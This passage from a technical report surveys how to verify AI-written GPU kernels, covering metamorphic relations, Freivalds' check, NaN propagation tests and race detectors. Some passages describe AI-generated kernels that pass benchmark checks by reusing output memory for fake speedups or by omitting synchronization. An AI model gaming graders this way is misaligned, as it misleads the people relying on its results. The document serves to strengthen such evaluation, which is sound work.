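*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, by Rishi Shah and Rishav Shrestha, uses a simpler bound of about 4ε√N times the scale of the values, where ε is the precision of the number format and N is the length of the sum. This bound is cruder than numoracle, but it needs neither a detailed reference nor earlier runs of a correct kernel. Shah and Shrestha tested it by adding errors of known size to correct outputs. Correct kernels had relative errors of about 3 × 10⁻⁷, the threshold was 3 × 10⁻⁵, and wrong kernels had errors of at least 2 × 10⁻³.

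### Checks that need no tolerance

Shah and Shrestha's verifier has twelve checks, which they call gates. Some compare numbers within a tolerance, for example at new array shapes or in 16-bit formats. Others check for a property that the candidate either has or lacks, so they need no tolerance.

One of these puts NaNs and infinities at known positions in the input and requires them to appear in the same positions in both outputs, with the same signs for the infinities. The usual formula can't check this by itself, because if y is infinite, the allowed difference is infinite too, and any finite x satisfies the inequality. PyTorch's comparison therefore handles such values separately, but KernelBench's random inputs rarely produce any.

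Another check detects candidates that return the same block of memory on every call, so each result overwrites the last. One matrix multiplication's recorded fourfold speedup came from reusing memory this way. The verifier also requires repeated runs to give identical outputs.

Shah and Shrestha ran ten of the gates on 2,638 AI-written Triton kernels from a public collection of training data. There was no separate record of correctness, so they counted a kernel as accepted by the system that produced it if the collection listed a speedup. KernelBench's older check, which has a tolerance of 0.01, accepted 93.7% of the kernels. But 1,043 of the 2,638, or 39.5%, failed at least one test that uses no tolerance.

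Most of those failures came from the NaN and infinity check, which 868 kernels failed. Without it, the total drops to 229, or 8.7%. Of these 229, 126 gave different outputs on repeated runs, 62 failed to run, 25 reused their output memory and 16 caused a GPU error. Some of the 62 may have failed to run because of the software on the test machine.

With the gates that use a tolerance included, 62.1% of the kernels failed at least one gate, or 42.9% without the NaN and infinity check. These figures are easier to dispute. Shah and Shrestha examined 31 kernels that KernelBench's check had accepted but their own verifier had rejected. They judged that 16 were clearly broken, that the verdict on eight depended on the tolerance, and that the other seven were outside the scope of the audit.

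### Whether the NaN test is fair

The test is justified because each kernel is supposed to replace a particular PyTorch module, so it should behave as that module does. A NaN during training usually spreads until someone notices it. A kernel that turns the NaN into an ordinary number hides the fault, and training continues with corrupted values. In Shah and Shrestha's own work, two bugs produced NaNs, and they noticed both because their kernels passed the NaNs on.

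However, Shah and Shrestha acknowledge that a kernel's author may never have intended to support such inputs. A kernel can also fail the test because of an ordinary coding choice. CUDA's fmaxf function returns the larger of two numbers, but if one of them is NaN, it returns the other. A ReLU written as fmaxf(x, 0) therefore turns NaN into 0, while PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN. When Zhang and colleagues had two language models review fast kernels, one model alone flagged 34 of them, mostly for differences of this kind. The researchers called these arguable correctness issues and did not count them as exploits.

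The 39.5% figure is a reasonable estimate of how many kernels are not exact replacements for their PyTorch modules, but it overstates how many would give wrong answers in ordinary use. The 8.7% figure is also an imprecise count of broken kernels, because it leaves out every wrong number that only a tolerance check could catch and includes kernels whose repeated runs may differ only by harmless rounding.

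A task's designer can state in advance whether NaN and infinity must carry through to the output. Whatever the rule, a candidate should fail if it returns NaN for ordinary finite inputs where the reference returns a number.

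## Writing metamorphic relations for numerical code

A grader with a fast and accurate reference should normally compare the code's outputs against it. That comparison can expose any sufficiently large error on the tested inputs, whereas a metamorphic relation exposes only errors that violate it. Relations become useful when no such reference is available.

A task may have no reference output, as in the nanogpt speedrun, where the grader has only an accuracy target. Training scripts need relations between whole runs, but the relations below can test the individual operations inside them.

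The reference may also be too slow at full size, especially in double precision. The grader can then compare the two programs on small arrays and use relations to test the candidate on large ones.

The reference may have the same bug as the candidate. Suppose the reference's attention mask lets each token attend to the next one, and the agent copies the mask. The outputs agree, but both programs violate the relation that changing a later token must not change the outputs at earlier positions.

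### From an idea to a usable relation

Orion, the compiler-testing tool based on equivalence modulo inputs, changed programs and kept the input fixed. A grader does the opposite, and it can find suitable changes to the input in five steps:

1. List the operation's symmetries and algebraic identities. Useful changes to try are adding a constant, scaling, reordering, and splitting the input into parts.
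2. Prove each relation from the formula that the reference uses.
3. Run the relation on the reference, with many inputs.
4. Set a tolerance.
5. Run the relation on mutants, which are copies of a correct program with deliberate faults, to see which faults it catches.

The proof has to use the exact formula because the textbook version may omit a term that matters. In the textbook version, layer normalization subtracts a row's average and divides by its standard deviation, so doubling the row doesn't change the output. PyTorch also adds 0.00001 to the variance before taking the square root. If the row's variance is also 0.00001, doubling the row increases the correct output by 26%.

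Testing a relation on the reference cannot replace proving it, because a false relation can hold on every input tested. For example, ReLU(x + y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) holds for every non-negative input, including all of KernelBench's usual ones, but with x = 1 and y = −1 the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. A grader that used this relation would reject correct kernels on such inputs and accept a kernel that returns its input unchanged.

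A relation can also be valid for some versions of a task but not others. *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates* (2026) tests neural networks that predict the solutions of network problems. Renumbering the nodes should only renumber the answer, but this relation can fail if the connections have a direction or the input includes positions. The method therefore solves the original and changed problems with a trusted solver before using the pair as a test.

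The tolerance has to cover rounding in the changed input as well as in the kernel. *Kernel Contracts* warns that a specification that states a relation without a tolerance will reject correct programs. For example, adding 100 to every entry of a softmax input should not change the output. But near 100, the 16-bit format BF16 can only represent multiples of 0.5, so rounding can change an entry by up to 0.25 and its exponential by up to 28%. Whole-number inputs avoid this problem here because BF16 stores the sums exactly.

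Testing a relation on mutants shows whether it can catch errors. For *KernelMutate*, Li and colleagues made 1,646 mutants of 90 AI-written CUDA kernels, each with one change to the source code. Nine of the changes affected only a function that the test program never called, so no test could have caught them, and they shouldn't count against a relation.

Choosing relations with particular faults in mind helps. In *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) put faults into 12 small programs, for example by breaking a conservation law or reversing a trend. Sets of relations that matched the kind of fault caught only 27.5% of the faults on average, but sets that did not match caught 6.1%. The difference fell short of the large effect the researchers had specified in advance.

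### Softmax

Adding a constant c to every entry of a row doesn't change the row's softmax, because it multiplies each exponential and their sum by e^c, which cancels. The outputs sum to 1 because their numerators add up to the shared denominator. Reordering the entries reorders the outputs in the same way, since the denominator doesn't depend on the order.

KernelBench once accepted a softmax kernel that stored every value one position too far to the right. For the row (0, 1, 2), the correct output is (0.090, 0.245, 0.665). If the first position contains 0 and the last value is lost, the faulty kernel returns (0, 0.090, 0.245). The table shows results for this kernel and several others in single precision.

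| Kernel | Output for (0, 1, 2) | Adding 100 changes nothing | Outputs sum to 1 | Reversing the row reverses the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (0.090, 0.245, 0.665) | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Stores values one place right, loses the last | (0, 0.090, 0.245) | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Stores values one place right, moves the last to the front | (0.665, 0.090, 0.245) | Holds | Holds | Fails |
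| Fills a leftover place with 0 | (0.083, 0.225, 0.610) | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Doesn't subtract the largest entry first | (0.090, 0.245, 0.665) | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Doubles every entry before the softmax | (0.016, 0.117, 0.867) | Holds | Holds | Holds |

Each relation catches something that another misses. Adding 100 exposes the kernel that doesn't subtract the largest entry, because e^100 overflows in single precision.

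The choice of reordering matters too. A test that shifts every input entry one place to the right, wrapping the last entry to the front, would miss the kernel that shifts its outputs in the same way. A random reordering of a long row will almost certainly expose that kernel's error.

Checking a row's sum is a weak test when the row is long. In KernelBench's softmax task, each output is so small that losing one hardly changes the total. The reordering check still works there if the grader compares relative differences, because neighboring outputs typically differ by tens of percent.

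All three relations accept the kernel that doubles its input. They would also accept a kernel that returns 1/3 for every entry. Another property of softmax exposes both kernels:

yᵢ / yⱼ = exp(xᵢ − xⱼ)

The ratio of two softmax outputs should equal e raised to the difference between their inputs. For the row (0, 1, 2), the second output should be 2.72 times the first, but the kernel that doubles its input makes it 7.39 times the first. This property and the requirement that the outputs sum to 1 together determine softmax completely.

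### GELU

GELU can be written with the error function erf, which satisfies erf(−x) = −erf(x):

GELU(x) = 0.5·x·(1 + erf(x/√2))

Subtracting the value at −x makes the two error-function terms cancel:

GELU(x) − GELU(−x) = 0.5·x·(1 + erf(x/√2)) + 0.5·x·(1 − erf(x/√2)) = x

At x = 1, the two values are 0.841 and −0.159, and their difference is 1. A kernel that leaves out the factor of 0.5 returns 1.683 and −0.317, which differ by 2. The grader can detect the mistake without calculating an error function.

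ReLU also satisfies the relation f(x) − f(−x) = x. At x = 1 it returns 1, at x = −1 it returns 0, and the difference is 1. A kernel that computes ReLU instead of GELU therefore passes at every x. A test against one known value catches the error, since GELU(1) should be 0.841 and the kernel returns 1.

### Matrix multiplication

Linearity, A(B + D) = AB + AD, is an obvious relation for a matrix product, but it misses a common kind of bug. Fast kernels usually split the inner dimension, along which they multiply and add, into blocks and add each block's result to a running total called an accumulator. A faulty kernel might overwrite the accumulator each time, so the output contains only the last block's result. That output is still linear in B, so the relation holds.

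Suppose A is the row (1, 2, 3, 4), B is a column of four ones and each block has two entries. The blocks contribute 3 and 7, so the answer is 10, but the faulty kernel returns 7. Doubling B doubles this wrong answer, and adding another column to B also gives consistent results, because the faulty kernel is still linear in B.

Splitting the inner dimension catches the bug. If A₁ and A₂ are the left and right halves of A, and B₁ and B₂ are the top and bottom halves of B, then

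AB = A₁B₁ + A₂B₂

The faulty kernel returns 3 and 7 for the two halves, which add up to 10, but it returns 7 for the whole product.

This test requires the kernel to accept a shorter inner dimension. If it supports only one shape, replacing half of A with zeros doesn't work as a substitute, because that only tests linearity again. The faulty kernel returns 0 with the right half set to zero and 7 with the left half set to zero, and these add up to 7, its answer for the full product.

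For a fixed shape, the grader can reorder the columns of A and the rows of B in the same way, which leaves the product unchanged. If it swaps the two halves of each, A becomes (3, 4, 1, 2) and the faulty kernel's answer changes from 7 to 3. A correct kernel's answer may change slightly because it adds the terms in a different order, so the tolerance should allow for the rounding error of a long sum.

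### Freivalds' check

Freivalds' method checks a claimed product C = AB without computing the product again. The grader draws a random vector w of zeros and ones and tests whether

A(Bw) = Cw

The left side needs two multiplications of a matrix by a vector, and the right side needs one. For n × n matrices, the number of operations in the check therefore grows with n², while in ordinary matrix multiplication it grows with n³. The candidate runs only once, and the grader does the rest with its own trusted code.

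If C is wrong, the check misses the error with probability at most 1/2. Any entry where C differs from AB lies in a column that corresponds to one element of w. Once the other elements are fixed, at most one of the two possible values of this element can make the errors in that entry's row cancel. Repeating the check with k independent vectors reduces the probability of a miss to at most 2^−k, which is less than one in a thousand for k = 10.

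*Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) gives an example of a fault that simpler checks miss. The correct product has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 6), but the fault swaps its columns, giving (6, 5) and (6, 7), which leaves all the row and column sums unchanged. Freivalds' check finds the fault with w = (1, 0), where it compares (5, 7) with (6, 6), and also with w = (0, 1). It misses the fault with (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the chance of a miss is exactly 1/2.

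Ji and colleagues propose drawing the elements of w from a normal distribution instead. In exact arithmetic, the check then misses a wrong product with probability zero. With rounding, the grader needs a tolerance, so it can still miss errors small enough to fall within it.

*Kernel Contracts* reports measurements of both the cost and this blind spot. On an H100 GPU in single precision, checking with ten vectors at once took the following share of the time needed for the multiplication itself:

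| Matrix size n | Added time |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 185% |
| 4,096 | 8.1% |
| 16,384 | 1.06% |
| 32,768 | 0.48% |

The check's arithmetic should add only about 0.7% at n = 4,096, but the check does little arithmetic for each number it reads, so memory speed limits it. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) points out that large matrices don't fit in the GPU's cache, so any check after the multiplication has to read them from main memory again. It also helps to handle the vectors together, since checking them one at a time added 55% at n = 4,096.

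The tests for *Kernel Contracts* measured the check's sensitivity by changing a single entry of a correct product. The check never detected changes of half its error threshold or less, and always detected changes of at least one and a half times the threshold. It raised no false alarms in 500 trials on correct products.

This check has no benefit for small matrices, because recomputing the product takes less computation. It is most useful for large products, particularly if the grader does its side of the calculation in double precision.

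### Attention

In an attention layer, each token has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The output for token i is a weighted average of the values. The weights come from a softmax over the dot products of token i's query with the keys, each divided by the square root of the key dimension. Language models usually add a causal mask, which lets each token use only itself and earlier tokens, so changing later tokens must not change the outputs for earlier ones.

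A grader can test a causal attention kernel on three tokens with the values 1, 3 and 8, setting all the queries to zero so that every visible token gets the same weight. The correct outputs are the running averages 1, 2 and 4. A kernel whose mask reaches one token too far returns 2, 4 and 4. If the grader changes the last value from 8 to 2, the second output should remain 2, but the faulty kernel's second output falls from 4 to 2.

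A real test should use random queries and replace everything after a randomly chosen position, because a mask may be wrong only at the edge of a block. The replacement values should be large so that even a small leak shows. They should also be finite, because a correct kernel may multiply hidden values by a weight of zero, and zero times infinity or NaN is NaN.

This relation cannot detect a mask that hides too much. If each token attends only to the tokens before it, and not to itself, later tokens still have no effect on earlier outputs. A second relation detects that error. Swapping the key and value of token 2 with those of token 3 should not change the output for token 3. With the original values, the correct output is 4 both before and after the swap. A kernel that hides the current token returns 2 before the swap (the average of 1 and 3) and 4.5 after it (the average of 1 and 8). This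 relation holds only if the kernel doesn't add positional information itself, as some attention kernels do.

Neither relation detects a kernel that omits the division by the square root of the vectors' dimension. Like doubling the input to softmax, this mistake scales the input by a constant, and the simplest way to catch it is to compare the kernel's output with a known correct output.

### Wrong functions with the right symmetry

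The main weakness of metamorphic testing is that any wrong function with the same symmetry passes, however many inputs the grader tries. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by a small slope, by default 0.01. For every c above 0 it satisfies

f(cx) = c·f(x)

A kernel that uses a slope of 0.1 also satisfies the relation, because both of its answers are wrong by the same factor. For the input −1 it returns −0.1 instead of −0.01, and for −2 it returns −0.2 instead of −0.02.

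If the relation holds for every positive c, then f(1) determines the function for all positive numbers and f(−1) determines it for all negative ones. A grader that also checks f(1) = 1 and f(−1) = −0.01 therefore rules out any other slope. Similarly, a matrix multiplication kernel that returns twice the right answer satisfies linearity, splitting and reordering, but it fails a test where A is the identity matrix, because the product should then equal B.

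These known values can come from a short calculation or from running the reference on a tiny input. It helps to list wrong functions that would satisfy all the chosen relations, then add a known value or another relation that excludes them.

### What researchers have proved for optimization models

Language models can turn a written planning problem into an optimization model, which states what to minimize and under which constraints. A solver then finds the best plan. In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, Li and Hai (2026) worked out which errors metamorphic relations can and cannot detect in such models when there is no correct answer to compare with.

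Li and Hai's tests use the role the text gives each number. For instance, raising a capacity can't make the best plan worse, and raising a price can't make the cheapest plan cheaper. They proved that a model that uses the numbers as the text describes will pass every test. In their experiments, the tests flagged none of the 326 correct models. Another method, which flags a model if a drastic change to a capacity barely affects the result, wrongly flagged 54.9% of them. A correct model's result can stay nearly the same after such a change if there was plenty of spare capacity.

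Suppose a firm needs ten trips, and each can be by van for $3 or by truck for $5. The cheapest plan costs $30. A faulty model multiplies the van price by ten, so its plan uses trucks and its total is $50. Raising either price never lowers that total, so a test that raises one price at a time and checks that the total doesn't fall will pass. But vans and trucks differ only in price in this problem, so exchanging their prices should leave the minimum cost at $30. The faulty model's total instead changes from $50 to $30.

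Li and Hai proved that testing one number at a time can't, in general, detect this kind of error, but that exchanging the numbers of two items can reveal it if the items have the same role. When they multiplied one number by ten in 750 models, the full set of tests caught 38.8% of the errors, and exchanges accounted for almost all of those caught.

All of the tests miss two other kinds of change. One is doubling the whole cost formula, which is harmless because the same plan remains the cheapest. The other is adding a constraint that doesn't affect the result on any tested input, though it might on others. The tests caught none of the 326 examples of these changes, as expected from the proofs.

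A trusted description also helped. The tests caught 42.9% of the models with a missing constraint when they could use a declared correct formulation, but none when they had to rely on the candidate model's own structure, because nothing in the candidate showed that a constraint was missing.

Comparing a single answer with the correct one also missed faults. Of 5,545 faulty models of the kinds the tests can detect, 1,321 still gave the right optimal value for the original numbers. The relations caught 40.4% of those. This is a weaker argument for using relations on kernels, because a grader with a reference can compare answers on any number of inputs.

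Guaranteeing no false alarms is harder for kernels, because a relation between floating-point outputs needs a tolerance for legitimate rounding. The method for finding blind spots still applies unchanged, since it only requires asking which faulty programs would give the same result as a correct one on every test.

### Relations proposed by language models

Finding relations takes expertise, so researchers have asked language models to propose them. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies that combine the two fields. In an early study of nine systems, many of ChatGPT's proposals were vague, unjustified or wrong. In a later study of 37 systems, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 proposed valid relations that human testers had overlooked and others that sounded plausible but were false. In a third, a model that had to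 check its own proposals and received feedback from experts found all 44 relations that experts had identified for a safety program, plus 24 more.

*MR-Coupler* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2026) measured how often the metamorphic relations a model proposes for ordinary Java code are wrong. The tool finds pairs of related functions, such as one that encrypts text and one that decrypts it, and prompts a model to write a test connecting them. It then runs the test with additional inputs on the original program and on mutants. It discards any test that passes less often on the original than on the mutants, because such a test is probably invalid.

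Across four models, between 5.5% and 14.2% of the runnable tests were false alarms, meaning they failed on code presumed correct. Simply asking the same models for tests gave 10.8% to 20.7%. For the best model, filtering with mutants reduced false alarms from 9.4% to 5.5%, but the number of real bugs found also fell, from 24 to 22 out of 50. People had originally found all 50 bugs with metamorphic tests, so the share found could be lower for other bugs.

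A relation can pass on correct code and still be invalid. Xu and colleagues had two people inspect 100 of the tests, who judged 89 correct, 8 incorrect and 3 too specialized to decide. Some of the incorrect tests stated relations that don't hold for unusual inputs, so a grader that deliberately uses such inputs would reject correct candidates. Current models are much stronger than the ones in these studies and may make fewer such mistakes.

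A grader's developers can have a model suggest relations, then apply the same five steps to each one. They should filter the suggestions with the reference and its mutants, never with the candidate, since a relation chosen because the candidate satisfies it can't reveal the candidate's bugs. For the same reason, the agent that wrote the candidate shouldn't choose the relations.

### Evidence on AI-written kernels

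There is very little direct evidence that metamorphic testing works on AI-written kernels. No published study appears to have tested a large collection of these kernels with relations like linearity or reordering and counted the bugs found.

*LARK* (2026) lists metamorphic testing among the methods that catch more errors than KernelBench's checks, but the metamorphic study it cites is from 2022, before KernelBench existed. *Kernel Contracts* lets a task define correctness through metamorphic relations, but tests only Freivalds' check and leaves the other relations for later work.

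*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* reports the closest results, from an audit of Triton kernels. The audit requires repeated runs to give identical outputs, which is a very simple metamorphic relation. A related test changes the order in which threads run. Most of the audit's other checks compare the kernel with a reference, so they provide no evidence about metamorphic relations.

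Mahathevan and colleagues used metamorphic tests to expose many failures in numerical code generated by sparse-array compilers, but language models may make different mistakes.

*KernelMutate* would be a good starting point for a direct test because Li and colleagues have released their materials, including the 136 kernels that passed five random draws but failed on other values. Running a fixed set of relations on those kernels, and on others that passed every test, would give a first estimate of how many bugs the relations catch and how often they raise false alarms.

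## Finding data races and memory errors

A metamorphic relation can also link two runs of a kernel on the same input. The GPU schedules the threads, and the order in which they run normally shouldn't change a correct kernel's result. This relation is useful because comparing outputs is a poor way to find mistakes in how threads share memory. A kernel with a data race may go wrong only when its threads run in an unusual order, and a kernel that reads uninitialized memory may happen to read the correct value.

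If a data race makes a kernel return a wrong result in one run in a thousand, the kernel still passes 100 test runs about 90% of the time, whatever inputs the grader chose. The failure rate can also change with the GPU model, the driver and whatever else the GPU is running, so a race that never shows up on an otherwise idle test machine may show up often on a busy one.

### A missing barrier

This kernel adds 64 numbers using two warps of 32 threads:

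```c
__global__ void sum64(const float *x, float *out) {
    __shared__ float s[64];
    int t = threadIdx.x;              // 0 to 63
    s[t] = x[t];
    __syncthreads();                  // the barrier
    if (t < 32) {
        float v = s[t] + s[t + 32];   // reads the other warp's numbers
        for (int d = 16; d > 0; d /= 2)
            v += __shfl_down_sync(0xffffffff, v, d);
        if (t == 0) *out = v;
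    }
}
```

Each thread copies one number into the shared array `s`. Threads 0 to 31 then each add two numbers, one of which the other warp stored. The loop combines the 32 partial sums with an instruction that lets a thread read a value from another thread in its warp.

Without the barrier, the kernel's result depends on timing and on what the second half of `s` contained beforehand, even when all 64 inputs are 1 and the answer should be 64.

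| Order of events | Earlier contents of the second half of `s` | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threads 32 to 63 write before the others read | Anything | 64 |
| Threads 0 to 31 read too early | Zeros | 32 |
| Threads 0 to 31 read too early | Fives | 192 |
| Threads 0 to 31 read too early | Ones, left by earlier work | 64 |

In the last row, the race happens but the result is still right. CUDA doesn't guarantee what shared memory contains when a block starts, so values from an earlier run may still be there. If a grader runs the same input many times in a row, those leftover values could be the correct ones and hide the bug. It's safer to run a different input between repetitions.

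### Same input, different schedule

Write K(x, σ) for the contents of memory after a kernel has run on input x with its threads in the order σ. The relation is

K(x, σ₁) = K(x, σ₂)

for any two orders that the GPU might choose. Checking it requires neither a reference nor a tolerance. If the kernel does the same arithmetic in the same order on both runs, even the rounding errors match, so the grader can compare the results bit for bit.

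Simply repeating the run tests this relation, but only for the orders that happen to occur. Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026), in *RESOLVE*, built a determinism tester that makes unusual orders more likely by delaying some of the threads. Delays in random places took hours per kernel in their pilot runs, so the tester works out beforehand where a delay could matter. It uses NVBit, an NVIDIA tool that inserts extra instructions into compiled GPU code, and makes three passes:

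1. It counts the kernel's memory accesses, to find out how much room a full record would need. Across 100 KernelBench tasks, the count ranged from under 100 million to over 100 billion.
2. It records the address and the thread for each access, using a random sample of blocks if there are too many. Two accesses to overlapping memory are a potential conflict if they come from different threads and at least one is a write.
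3. It runs the kernel again and delays threads by up to 5,000 clock cycles just before the accesses that might conflict. For a conflict between blocks, it delays some blocks more than others. For a conflict inside a block, it does the same with warps.

After each run, the tester hashes all the memory, not only the output. It stops as soon as a run's hash differs from that of the undisturbed run.

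The tester uses a potential conflict only to decide where to insert a delay. In sum64, thread 0 reads a number that thread 32 wrote, so the tester finds a potential conflict whether or not the barrier is there. It then delays the second warp's writes. With the barrier, the first warp waits and the result is still 64. Without it, the first warp reads the old contents of `s`, and the result usually changes.

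Vedadi Gargary and colleagues tried this on 100 kernels that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for KernelBench's single-operation tasks. The tester found no potential conflicts in 41 of them, so it could skip the delays. The other 59 had potential conflicts in shared memory, and eight of those also had potential conflicts between blocks in global memory. Testing a kernel took a median of 88 seconds. At that rate, testing all 65,700 candidates that METR's kernel evaluation could produce would take about 1,600 GPU-hours, while testing only the fastest accepted candidate for each of its 219 tasks would take about five.

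Because the tester works on compiled code, it can check kernels written in CUDA, Triton or any other language for NVIDIA GPUs. Like metamorphic testing in general, it can miss a kernel that is wrong in the same way every time. The kernel that left out half of a sum because of a wrong loop bound would pass. In RESOLVE, the determinism test comes first, followed by a simplification of the kernels and a formal proof that they match.

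### What the tester missed

To evaluate the tester, Vedadi Gargary and colleagues had an agent plant synchronization faults in the 100 kernels. The agent deleted barriers, moved them past the next memory access, narrowed them to fewer threads, or made several threads write to the same place. In many of the 400 attempts, the agent found nothing suitable to change or produced a program that didn't run, which left 143 mutants.

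The tester caught 92 of them. Of these, 90 gave different results in ordinary repeated runs, and only two needed a delay.

The researchers then reviewed the 51 misses with an agent's help. In three, the fault was in code that never runs. In 28, there was a race that never changed the final result, which can happen when two threads write the same number to the same place.

In the remaining 20, the race was between threads of one warp. The tester can't separate those threads, because the instructions around each inserted delay bring the warp back together before it continues. It also can't delay the GPU's asynchronous loads, which copy data in the background, or expose a conflict between blocks that never run at the same time.

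Plain repetition looks very effective in this experiment, and every grader should do it because it takes only a few extra runs. The team's default was four ordinary runs. But deleting a barrier at random tends to break a kernel in obvious ways, whereas a candidate that has passed a grader's output comparisons has already given acceptable answers several times, so any race left in it is more likely to be one that rarely shows.

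### Races in mega-kernels

The same team found such races in published software. They tested three mega-kernels, each of which runs a large part of a model in a single kernel launch. All three gave results that varied from run to run, and agents traced the variation to four causes.

Two are plainly bugs in LUCE, which runs all 24 layers of a small language model in one launch. LUCE has its own barrier, which synchronizes blocks by counting them as they arrive, but block 0 resets the counters when other blocks may already be arriving. In LUCE's attention code, several blocks also write to the same scratch memory because the address formula omits the block and the attention head.

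The other two causes are in FlashMoE and FastMoE, which handle mixture-of-experts layers. Such a layer sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. When an expert is full, the layer drops any further tokens sent to it. In both programs, the order in which blocks arrive determines which tokens the layer drops. The reference implementations that Vedadi Gargary and colleagues knew of always drop the same tokens.

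Only LUCE's barrier bug appeared reliably in ordinary runs, and two of the other three problems appeared only with delays. In all four, blocks share global memory, which happens in only eight of the KernelBench kernels. A tester's success on simple kernels is therefore a poor guide to its performance on heavily fused ones.

Agents repaired all four problems, in the sense that the tester no longer found any variation. Three of the repairs changed the running time by less than 2%, but the one in FastMoE made the kernel 10.5% slower. If a grader rewards speed and never checks for races, an agent can gain a few percent in speed by leaving out synchronization.

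### Correct kernels whose results vary

The two token-dropping cases may not be bugs, since a user might not care which tokens an overloaded expert drops. The results of some other kernels vary only because of rounding. CUDA's atomicAdd function adds a number to a memory location in one indivisible step, so threads can share a running total without losing any additions. But it doesn't fix the order of the additions, so the rounding can differ from run to run. A grader that requires identical bits will reject such a kernel even if every result is accurate.

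Vedadi Gargary and colleagues consider this a minor drawback, because only one of their 100 kernels used atomicAdd on floating-point numbers. It may matter more for other sets of kernels. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* reports an audit of 2,638 Triton kernels in which at least 126, or about 5%, gave different outputs on repeated runs, though some of those presumably had real races.

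A grader can often tell harmless variation from a real race by using small whole numbers as inputs. Single precision stores every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216) exactly, so the order of the additions doesn't matter as long as no partial sum exceeds that size. The partial sums of 1,000 whole numbers between −100 and 100, for example, never exceed 100,000 in size. With such inputs, a correct atomicAdd kernel returns the same bits every time, while a race that loses a number or counts it twice will usually change the total.

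This works for sums, matrix products and convolutions, but not for softmax, because exponentials are rarely whole numbers. For operations like softmax, a grader can check whether the variation between runs stays within the rounding error it already allows. If the user needs reproducible results, the task instructions can require every run to produce identical bits.

### Race detectors

Race detectors look for conflicting memory accesses, whether or not they affect the result. This overlaps only partly with checking whether results vary. The 28 harmless-looking mutants had races but gave constant results, and the results of a kernel that uses atomicAdd can vary without a race.

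The standard tool is NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer, whose Racecheck component monitors a running program's accesses to shared memory. It can catch bugs that output comparison misses. When Martínez and Sorensen removed a barrier from a softmax kernel, KernelBench still accepted the kernel, but Racecheck flagged the race.

Racecheck doesn't cover global memory, so all four problems in the mega-kernels are outside its scope. It may also raise false alarms. Martínez and Sorensen found that it reported races in NVIDIA's fast matrix multiplication kernels, and they took this as a sign that it wrongly flags optimized code. But they didn't prove that those kernels were free of races, and professionals' code does contain races.

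For KernelMutate, Li and colleagues ran Compute Sanitizer on their 838 AI-written CUDA programs. It returned a result for 778 and flagged 50 for memory errors or possible races, using about five minutes of GPU time per program. Among the 548 programs that had passed five random draws, it flagged two that every other method had missed. Those are few finds for the time spent, but most of the programs perform simple operations that need little communication between threads.

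*SuperCollider* (Stephenson, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that keeps no record of past accesses. After each ordinary read, it waits a random time and reads the same location again. If the value has changed, another thread must have written to that location without synchronization. After each ordinary write, it waits and checks that the value is still there. It skips atomic operations and other accesses that programmers use to communicate between threads, because those locations may legitimately change at any time.

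In sum64 without its barrier, thread 0 might read an old 0 from `s[32]`, wait, and then read a 1. The detector reports this race even if nothing compares the final sum. If the old value was already 1, both reads return 1 and the detector reports nothing.

For races inside a warp, the detector separately checks whether several of the warp's threads are about to write to the same address. This could catch some conflicts that RESOLVE's delays can't. The detector also shuffles the order of blocks and warps so that accesses that are normally far apart in time may collide.

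Stephenson and colleagues found more than 90 races in CUDA libraries and benchmarks, and one in NVIDIA's CUDA Programming Guide. They report no false alarms, which follows from the design, since the value at an ordinary location doesn't change between the two reads in a correct program.

| Method | Where it can find races | What it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Anywhere, if the result changes | Only the kernel | A few extra runs |
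| RESOLVE's delays | Shared and global memory, except within a warp | Compiled code | Median of 88 seconds per simple kernel |
| Racecheck | Shared memory | Compiled code | Compute Sanitizer often slows a program more than 1,000-fold |
| SuperCollider | Shared, global and tensor memory, even between separate kernels | CUDA source and a modified compiler | No extra memory, moderate slowdown |

Stephenson and colleagues note that some other research tools keep a full record of memory accesses and can detect subtler races. One of these tools needs 9 times the program's memory and another needs 17 times, so neither can be used on kernels that already fill much of the GPU's memory.

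A detector may report a race that never changes the result, and the tester must then decide whether to count it against a candidate. Stephenson and colleagues argue that programmers should remove such races, because the CUDA language doesn't define the behavior of a program with a race. In their example, every thread of a block sets a shared counter to 0, waits at a barrier, and then adds 1 to the counter four times with atomicAdd. The initial writes race, but with 256 threads the total is still correctly 1,024 on current systems, since all the threads write the same 0.

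But a compiler is allowed to assume that the program has no races. In a hypothetical optimization, it could infer that only one thread ever sets the counter, and therefore that the block has only one thread, and replace the whole calculation with the number 4. A grader that only measures how well an agent writes kernels for one machine can probably ignore these races, but they are a risk in code that people will recompile for years.

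### Memory errors

Reading or writing the wrong memory often causes no visible error. PyTorch allocates GPU memory in large blocks and divides them among a program's arrays. A kernel that reads or writes past the end of one array usually stays within the same block, so the hardware doesn't block the access.

| Fault | Why the output can still match | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Writes past the end of an array | The damage is somewhere else | Put guard regions around the array and inspect them afterwards |
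| Reads past the end of an array | The extra values are zeros | Change the guard values and require the same output |
| Reads memory that nothing has filled | It holds zeros or an old answer | Fill free memory with junk beforehand |
| Overwrites its input | The grader looks only at the returned array | Take a snapshot of the input and compare |
| Keeps results or buffers between calls | The grader uses one input, or uses each result at once | Mix calls with different inputs and recheck old results |
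| Uses far more memory than the reference | The output is correct | Measure peak memory |

To make a guard region, the grader allocates more memory than the array needs, puts the array in the middle and fills both ends with a known pattern. If the pattern has changed after the run, the candidate wrote outside the array. Fast kernels often load four numbers at a time and require the array to start at an address that is a multiple of 16 bytes, so the guard's length has to preserve that alignment or correct kernels will fail.

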